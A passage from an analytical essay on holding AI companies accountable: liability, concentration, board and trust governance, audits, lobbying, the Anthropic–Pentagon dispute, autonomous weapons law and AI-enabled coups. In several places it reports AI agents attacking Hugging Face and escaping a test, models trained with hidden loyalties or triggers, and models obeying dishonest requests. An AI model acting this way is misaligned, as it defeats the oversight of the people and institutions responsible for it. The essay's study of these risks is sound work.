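Opponents of stricter liability say it will discourage useful products, and economics partly supports them. A developer receives only some of the benefits of its product, because customers rarely pay the full amount it is worth to them and other people gain for free. If the developer must pay for all of the harm, it may abandon a product that does more good than harm. Suppose the scheduling agent produces $30 million of benefits and $10 million of harm a year, and the developer earns $8 million after its other costs. Under strict liability, the developer would lose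 $2 million a year and withdraw the agent, even though it leaves society $20 million better off.

The developer could raise its price if hospitals see the value. It could also make the agent less harmful, which is the purpose of the rule. If neither works, a legislature could apply a negligence standard to products like this one and reserve strict liability for systems whose worst accidents would be catastrophic, similar to how the law treats explosives and tigers.

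Developers of open models have a stronger objection to liability. They earn little or nothing from most users and cannot monitor them. If a developer had to pay for whatever anyone did with its models, it would probably stop releasing them. Small hospitals would lose software that they can inspect and run themselves, and everybody would depend more on a few companies. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for defects. The exemption protects volunteers reasonably well. The case for exempting a wealthy company is weaker if it releases a model after its own tests showed that the model could help someone build a weapon, since the company knew the danger and could not undo the release.

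Liability can also protect large companies from competition. A large company can employ 50 lawyers and buy $20 billion of insurance, which a new firm cannot. Hawley opposes letting the companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption or help write the rules, and presents liability as a better way to restrain them. But expensive liability could leave the same few companies in charge.

Exempting small firms from the duty to insure would remove it where the judgment-proof problem is worst, and might encourage large companies to move their riskiest work into small ones. It seems better to base the duty on how much damage a system could do. A start-up that makes appointment reminders would then pay almost nothing, while one whose model could cause a $100 billion disaster would pay as much as a large company would for the same risk. If it could not find an insurer, that would be a reason to delay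 the model's release.

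## Who can check the people who run AI companies

A few executives usually decide when to release a model, though a developer that cannot find an insurer may have to delay its release. Other people can restrain those executives only if they can find out what the company plans, object to it, and impose consequences if it goes ahead. Customers and governments can also restrain a company by switching to another supplier, if one exists.

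### How concentrated frontier AI is

A few companies control frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but no single number measures how concentrated that control is. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, because training such a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers, covering only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total computing power. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset had risen from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent, and machines in the United States had about three-quarters of it. Ownership is also a poor guide to who controls the models, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

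Market share measures how many customers depend on each company. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated from a survey of American businesses that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40 percent of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring such shares and adding them up. The three leaders alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and under American guidelines any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Yet two years earlier Menlo had put OpenAI at 50 percent and Anthropic at 12, so the leaders could not count on keeping their customers. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its figures leave out consumers, among whom ChatGPT was far ahead.

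The number of AI developers can make power over AI look more widely spread than it is. By mid-2025 the research institute Epoch AI had found more than 30 models trained with at least as much computation as GPT-4, from about a dozen developers. This threshold stays fixed while the best models improve, so the count can rise even if the leading developers are getting further ahead. The developers are also not fully independent. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and most of the industry buys chips from Nvidia.

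None of the three measures accounts for whether anyone can overrule a company's executives. Ten developers whose founders answer to nobody might be more worrying than three overseen by strong boards and regulators.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. But within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

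OpenAI's directors had trouble getting information from the start. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. The board then told the public almost nothing about its reasons for removing Altman, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to him or their own financial interests. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

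A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if using it might destroy the company. That is true even if the staff saved the company from a hasty board, as someone who trusts Altman could argue.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, have had some success in checking OpenAI. In late 2024 the company announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with them. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But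 when the arrangement began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been overseeing their own decisions.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates the two roles more clearly. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together have 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports, but people who bought its shares cannot outvote the founders.

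Anthropic's charter entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain important board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees can impose consequences only by replacing directors. They have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

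Even the trust's power over directors may have limits. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, a critic complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter as of October that would let stockholders do this without the trust's consent, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. At that time, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, and the chief executive could break a tie. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that after the listing, appointing or removing one director in the trust's majority requires the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.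 If so, the trust can't be sure of a majority in a dispute with them.

The trustees also choose their own successors. This protects them from investors, but it means no outside body can question or replace them. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Founders who cannot lose a vote

| Company | Who chooses the board | What other shareholders can do |
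|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Receive profits, and sell their shares |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders can decide the other seats | Cast up to 49.9 percent of the general votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent of the votes | Cast up to about 39 percent |
| SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026 | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Vote, but not outvote him |

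Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. If every other shareholder opposed him in a vote on the safety of a model, he would win with 61 percent to their 39. Musk reportedly held about 42 percent of SpaceX's shares and 79 percent of its votes before it bought xAI. He has less control at Tesla, where each share has one vote. In 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he did not want to build a "robot army" if they could later remove him. His worry is understandable, but the possibility of removal is what makes a chief executive answer to a board.

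A reasonable defence of founder control is that investors may want a risky product released quickly, and a founder who can ignore them can wait. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes Anthropic's arrangements as this kind of insulation from investors. It also notes that Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. Even if the founders are careful now, outsiders have to hope that they stay careful.

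### Evaluators and auditors

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work continuously inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a problem as it developed. METR's researchers arrived only after the Hugging Face attack, but an evaluator already at OpenAI in June might have asked why the test was still running.

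The power of an outside monitor working inside an AI company depends on her contract. If the company can end it, choose her replacement or stop her from publishing, she can object to what she sees but can't impose consequences. Daily contact can also make her more sympathetic to the people she is watching. American bank regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks, with a legal right to see records. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis still found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks.

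Illinois SB 315 requires audits of large AI developers. A legal requirement is better than an audit by invitation, because a company cannot withdraw it after a critical report. But compulsory audits can still fail, as financial auditing shows. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its books and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed huge debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then created a public body to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring them.

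Accountants agree on what a correct balance sheet looks like, but there is less agreement on which test results would make an AI model safe to release. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but a company might pass every audit of its procedures and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI supports annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and its support matters more if the auditors can publish what they find.

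### What European regulators can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office can take the following steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for access to the model and its source code.
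3. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, no other outside body has all three powers so fully. A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, and losing the European market would cost it much more. But the AI Office needs people who understand the models, and the companies it regulates pay such people far more. The Commission must also consider the American government's threats of tariffs over European regulation of technology companies. As with the EU's reporting rules, it is unclear how far these powers cover tests of unreleased models.

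Patients have no direct part in this process. A company that builds products on a model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules, but a patient would normally have to go to a national authority, and she would need to know which system had harmed her.

In the United States, state officials do much of the work of checking the people who run AI companies. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it usually begins after something has gone wrong.

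### Letters and resignations

Employees know more about a company's work than its directors or regulators do, and skilled ones are hard to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The employees had changed Google's decision but had no power to make the change permanent, and Google removed the restriction in February 2025.

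Employees who speak out can lose money. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released people from the agreements. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. An employee who resigns over safety usually gets public attention only once, and loses access to the inside information that made her warnings useful.

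Employees also have their own interests. The letter that restored Altman in 2023 weakened the board, and its signatories stood to gain from the share sale. But staff sometimes act against their employer's commercial interest. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in its lawsuit against the Pentagon (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

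### How companies influence the rules

Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, not just AI, and exclude election spending, which can be much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who prefer light national rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on the safety of frontier models and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules.

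The industry's money goes to both sides, but it comes from the companies that the rules would govern, while the hospital's patients have no fund. Spending against one legislator may also discourage others who never hear from a lobbyist, which is an example of power affecting people it isn't used on.

Companies have also asked Congress to pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI. The House voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the officials considered too burdensome. The order cannot repeal state laws, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

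Pre-emption is reasonable if a strong national law replaces the state laws. A developer sells the same model in every state, and fifty sets of audits would cost a great deal without a proportionate gain in safety. But Congress could remove the state laws and put little in their place. The states would then lose their power to demand information, and companies would have less reason to accept a national law.

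A company can also support a bill because of what the bill exempts it from. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from some liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety reports. Time had earlier reported that in 2022, a year before Altman toured the world calling for regulation, OpenAI asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk.

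Advising the government, like lobbying it, can raise the question of who checks the people who run AI companies. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Meridian, a panel to advise the Pentagon on future military technology. Elon Musk, who sells rockets and AI to the government, is one of its leaders, along with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued, alleging that the panel breaks the law on open meetings and balanced membership, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). On 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records. The Pentagon had promised to keep them, but Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says* reports that she saw this as asking for trust without verification. The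 suit is still undecided.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. It argued that pausing while others continued would leave the field to less careful developers.

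The argument may be right, and it is better for a company to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly. But competition was the most likely reason to break the promise, so the new version no longer binds the company in the cases where the old one mattered most. Customers and journalists could criticise the change but not prevent it.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls on companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A company that dropped its auditor would mainly risk angering the president. That could be a serious threat to a company with large government contracts, but the president would choose whom to punish, whereas a law would at least set the same penalty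 for his friends and critics.

### When companies ask for regulation

AI companies have also supported some regulation, which suggests that avoiding rules is not their only aim. Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to create an agency to license powerful models. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI also supports federal testing before release and told California's governor in October that it favours "effective shutdown controls".

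A company may want rules because it would lose ground to competitors if it were careful alone. If each developer would test for another two months provided its competitors did too, a law can bring about the extra testing by requiring it of all of them. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause is then an argument for regulation.

Lawmakers also need to know what the companies know. A legislator who has never seen an agent escape from a test will probably write a poor rule for preventing such escapes. After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders learned what the agents had been doing, largely because OpenAI gave investigators its records.

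Regulators who rely on a company's expertise can give it control over its own oversight. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation criticised the regulators for delegating too much. Boeing's engineers knew the plane best, but the regulators needed some way to check what the engineers told them.

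When AI companies support a bill, we can ask what it would make them do that they don't already do. A company that already publishes safety reports loses little by endorsing a law that requires them, although the law may prevent it from stopping later. It gives up more by accepting an auditor it did not choose or a regulator that can delay its next model. We can also ask which companies could comply, because an expensive licence or compulsory insurance is harder for a small company to afford than for the largest developers.

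### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Sometimes a government pushes an AI company to remove limits that the company wants to keep. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

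The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work, unless it agreed by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also said that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

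Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, and in March the department designated the company under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
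|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Whether the supplier must have bad intentions | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The government's failure to follow the required procedure | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | The broad ban is unlawful | The exclusion from the department's contracts stands |

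The appeals court could uphold one designation without rejecting the California ruling because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, on much the same facts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's two-to-one decision because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

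On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, defence contractors may have to remove Claude from their work for the department.

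#### The case for the government

Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that makes rules for them, but not Anthropic's founders or trustees. If a company can decide which lawful operations its software will support, officials have to answer for the results of decisions they do not control. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on.

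A commander cannot renegotiate a contract in the middle of a battle. The government pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from a health agency, and claimed that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms. The appeals court accepted that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its parameters, and one of the judges called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A government may reasonably worry that a developer's values, or even a hidden loyalty, will affect what a model does.

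Many people who admire Anthropic's limits on government use of its models would object if another developer refused to let the government use its model to investigate tax fraud by the rich or to enforce a civil rights law.

#### The case for the company

Anthropic said its testing showed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable should say so, even to an army. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with information about Americans. "All lawful uses" is therefore a weak limit where the law is out of date, and the department's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret.

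The restrictions also gave Anthropic less control than a "veto" would. They were contract terms, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, which is hard to reconcile with the government's claim.

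The government could have declined to renew the contract, as the California court pointed out, but it went much further. Anthropic now argues that the appeals court's decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would cover a transport company that refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

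#### Who should set the limits

The government has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how the armed forces fight, and Anthropic did not dispute that. But this does not give the government a right to every company's help, or a right to ruin a company that refuses. Anthropic could decline to sell Claude for autonomous weapons without preventing the country from having them.

That reasoning depends on the government having other good suppliers. If one developer were far ahead of the rest, its refusal could determine what the army could do, and the government's complaint about an unelected veto would be much stronger. But if the government can destroy a supplier for refusing, the others have a strong reason to agree to anything, and the public loses one of the few parties that know what the systems cannot safely do.

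The outcome for OpenAI also makes the original demand harder to understand. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The wording and enforcement of these limits may differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI says the role of companies is to help "inform those decisions, not make them alone", and that it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses of AI.

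Legislation would be better than either side's terms, because Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier and every president until it votes to change them. Without legislation, a company can keep its two restrictions only while it can afford to lose the department as a customer. The department and a few suppliers will keep setting the limits in private, and the public will probably hear about them only when the next negotiation breaks down.

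## What happens to accountability when AI replaces soldiers and officials

Even with a supplier willing to sell him software, a leader who wants to use force illegally needs people to carry out his orders, and they may refuse or tell others what he asked. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to drag the legislators out, which Yoon denied. Kwak did not do it. Within hours the legislators voted to end martial law, and four months later the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office.

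Officials can also refuse orders. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and then his deputy resigned instead. The next official in line carried out the order, but the two refusals showed the public what Nixon was doing, and within weeks he had to accept a new prosecutor.

Subordinates also have a personal reason to refuse, because a court can punish them for obeying an illegal order. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, protected some of the villagers by landing between them and the soldiers, and he reported the killing. A year later Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier, wrote to officials in Washington about what men from the unit had told him, and the army opened a serious investigation. A court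 martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 people. He said he had been following orders, but that is no defence when any ordinary person would know the order was illegal.

My Lai also shows how weak this check can be. Most of the soldiers obeyed, officers concealed the massacre for more than a year, and Calley was the only person convicted. An AI system that replaced those soldiers would not fear a court-martial, and prosecutors could not persuade it to testify against its commander by offering a lighter sentence.

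### Whether a commander would answer for autonomous weapons

Military law already has a rule, called command responsibility, for blaming a commander who did not personally give a criminal order. After the Second World War, an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita of failing to control troops who had killed civilians in the Philippines, and he was hanged in 1946. Critics have long objected that nobody proved he knew about the killings. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out the conditions more carefully. A military commander is criminally responsible if:

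1. forces under his effective control commit war crimes or similar crimes because he failed to control them properly;
2. he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing such crimes or were about to;
3. he did not take all the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them for prosecution.

Being far from the troops can help a commander avoid conviction. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, for murders and rapes committed by his militia in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had made too little allowance for the difficulty of supervising troops in another country.

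Each part of the rule becomes harder to apply when a weapon selects its own targets.

| What a prosecutor must show | With human troops | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Someone under the commander committed a crime | A soldier knowingly shot a prisoner | The weapon has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime |
| The commander had effective control | He could give orders and enforce them | He chose when and where to launch it, but may have had no time to stop a strike |
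| He knew or should have known | Reports, rumours and earlier crimes | Test results and logs of earlier strikes, if he could get and understand them |
| He failed to prevent or punish the crime | He could have trained, arrested or reported the soldiers | He could have withdrawn the weapon, but he has nobody to punish |

The obstacle in the first row is the most serious, because command responsibility depends on somebody else's crime. If nobody else committed one, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander himself did, for instance by launching the weapon to kill civilians. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so a careless launch might not be enough. This is close to the gap that Sparrow predicted, but a legislature could reduce it by making commanders responsible for a weapon's unlawful attacks as if a soldier had carried them out.

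With that change, the other conditions could work quite well. If a weapon had twice mistaken an ambulance for an armoured vehicle and the commander had read the reports, he should have known that it might happen again. Logs might be more reliable evidence of this than testimony from soldiers who protect one another. But the commander may never see the test results if the supplier doesn't share them. He may also be the only person left to blame, and the person best placed to stop an inquiry from starting. If AI has replaced his subordinates, prosecutors may lack the testimony they usually use to build a case against a senior officer.

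A state can be liable even if no individual is guilty. A 1977 treaty makes a country at war responsible for violations by its armed forces, which would include an unlawful strike by an autonomous weapon. But victims rarely have a court where they can enforce that responsibility.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They didn't agree on which people, or on how much control those people need.

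In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on an international instrument, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own page, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's parties start negotiating rules in November.

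About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules but did not get them. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), and all 128 parties to the convention must agree to a decision. The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend whether to make it binding.

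Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and limits on the rest. The UN secretary-general had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently.

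The decision is better than nothing because the experts now have to draft something, but the consensus rule lets the countries that make the weapons block any limit on them. Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. The United States and Russia never joined that ban, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left it because they fear an invasion. A treaty without the main military powers could still influence what other armies buy.

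Even a strong agreement under the convention might not protect people from their own government, because the convention covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots and other internal disturbances. If Yoon had sent autonomous drones to the National Assembly, its rules would probably not have applied.

### Taking power without supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but that mature democracies rarely have even attempts, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do so too. Their argument runs as follows:

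1. Even dictators need many people to fight, administer and work for them, which limits what they can do.
2. AI systems that outperform the best human experts, and can control robots, could replace these people.
3. One person or a small group might control the systems.
4. That group could then seize power, and keep it, without persuading many others to help.

The third step could happen openly. A government might replace soldiers or officials for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival country. The head of state often commands the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to ask that the machines obey him. If their designers don't decide what the machines should do when his orders conflict with the law, the machines may follow the orders. This is more likely in a war or an emergency, when people have less time to check. The danger is hard to remove because most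 of the leader's orders are legitimate.

It could also happen secretly. A system with a hidden loyalty would seem to serve the army or ministry that bought it while serving someone else. The report considers executives at a leading AI developer best placed to arrange this. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a particular signal appears. In 2025, though, the three researchers thought such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. Hiding one would become easier if AI systems took over most of the developer's research, because fewer people would see the work.

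Finally, a few people could have much more capable AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and a government might merge them into one project for security. Within a company, safety rules that keep dangerous abilities from the public and most employees might not apply to the chief executive, so a sensible rule can also concentrate power. Exclusive access would make it easier to give an AI a hidden loyalty and harder for outsiders to find it.

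A leader could use the same advantages without a sudden coup. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax authority can examine 1 percent of returns a year. With cheap AI, it could examine every return from people who gave money to the opposition, and each audit would be lawful. If AI systems also did the work of an electoral commission, there would be fewer officials to notice if someone changed the rules for counting votes.

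Aligning AI does not remove this danger. *Alignment* usually means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, and a perfectly aligned system could still serve a tyrant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore lists takeover by whoever controls very advanced AI as a separate problem from takeover by the AI itself.

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" without estimating its probability, and the conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. The claim that rulers need other people's cooperation is well supported. It is less certain that replacement would go far enough to end that need before someone stopped it. The soldiers, officials and engineers who would have to hand over their work can still refuse, and legislators can refuse to fund the machines. That opportunity disappears gradually, and people may not notice when refusing stops making a difference.

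### What happens when one model does the work of 500 people

Replacing many people with copies of one AI model can change the chance that someone refuses to carry out an unlawful plan. Suppose the plan needs 500 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. On average, five people would refuse.

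Now suppose that 500 copies of one AI model do the work, and there is again a 1 percent chance that the model is built in a way that makes it refuse this kind of order. Copies with the same parameters will tend to make the same choice when they receive the same order. The average number of refusals is still five, but now there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 500.

| Who receives the order | Average refusals | Chance that all 500 comply |
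|---|---|---|
| 500 people who decide independently | 5 | 0.7 percent |
| 500 people with an even chance that everyone believes the order is lawful; if they don't, each has a 2 percent chance of refusing | 5 | 50 percent |
| 500 copies of one model that all decide alike | 5 | 99 percent |
| 500 copies of a model with a 99 percent chance of refusing such orders | 495 | 1 percent |

The second row shows how much the result for people depends on whether they decide independently. People in the same unit hear the same justification, fear the same punishment and watch one another, and the leader can choose a unit he trusts. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants followed an experimenter's orders to give someone what they believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused first, only 4 of 40 went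 that far, so refusal can spread too. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

The copies would not behave exactly alike either, because models' output is partly random and each copy sees different information. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 took part. The others may have been busy with other tasks, so we can't tell whether any of them refused. In the cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues, models that usually obeyed dishonest requests cheated less when their instructions banned the particular lie. How people build and instruct a model seems able to change its behaviour a great deal, in either direction.

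A person who refuses an order is also a witness to it. If a leader asks ten officers in turn and the first nine refuse, those nine know what he wanted. If he reworded the order ten times for a machine instead, nobody else would know unless someone else kept and read the record.

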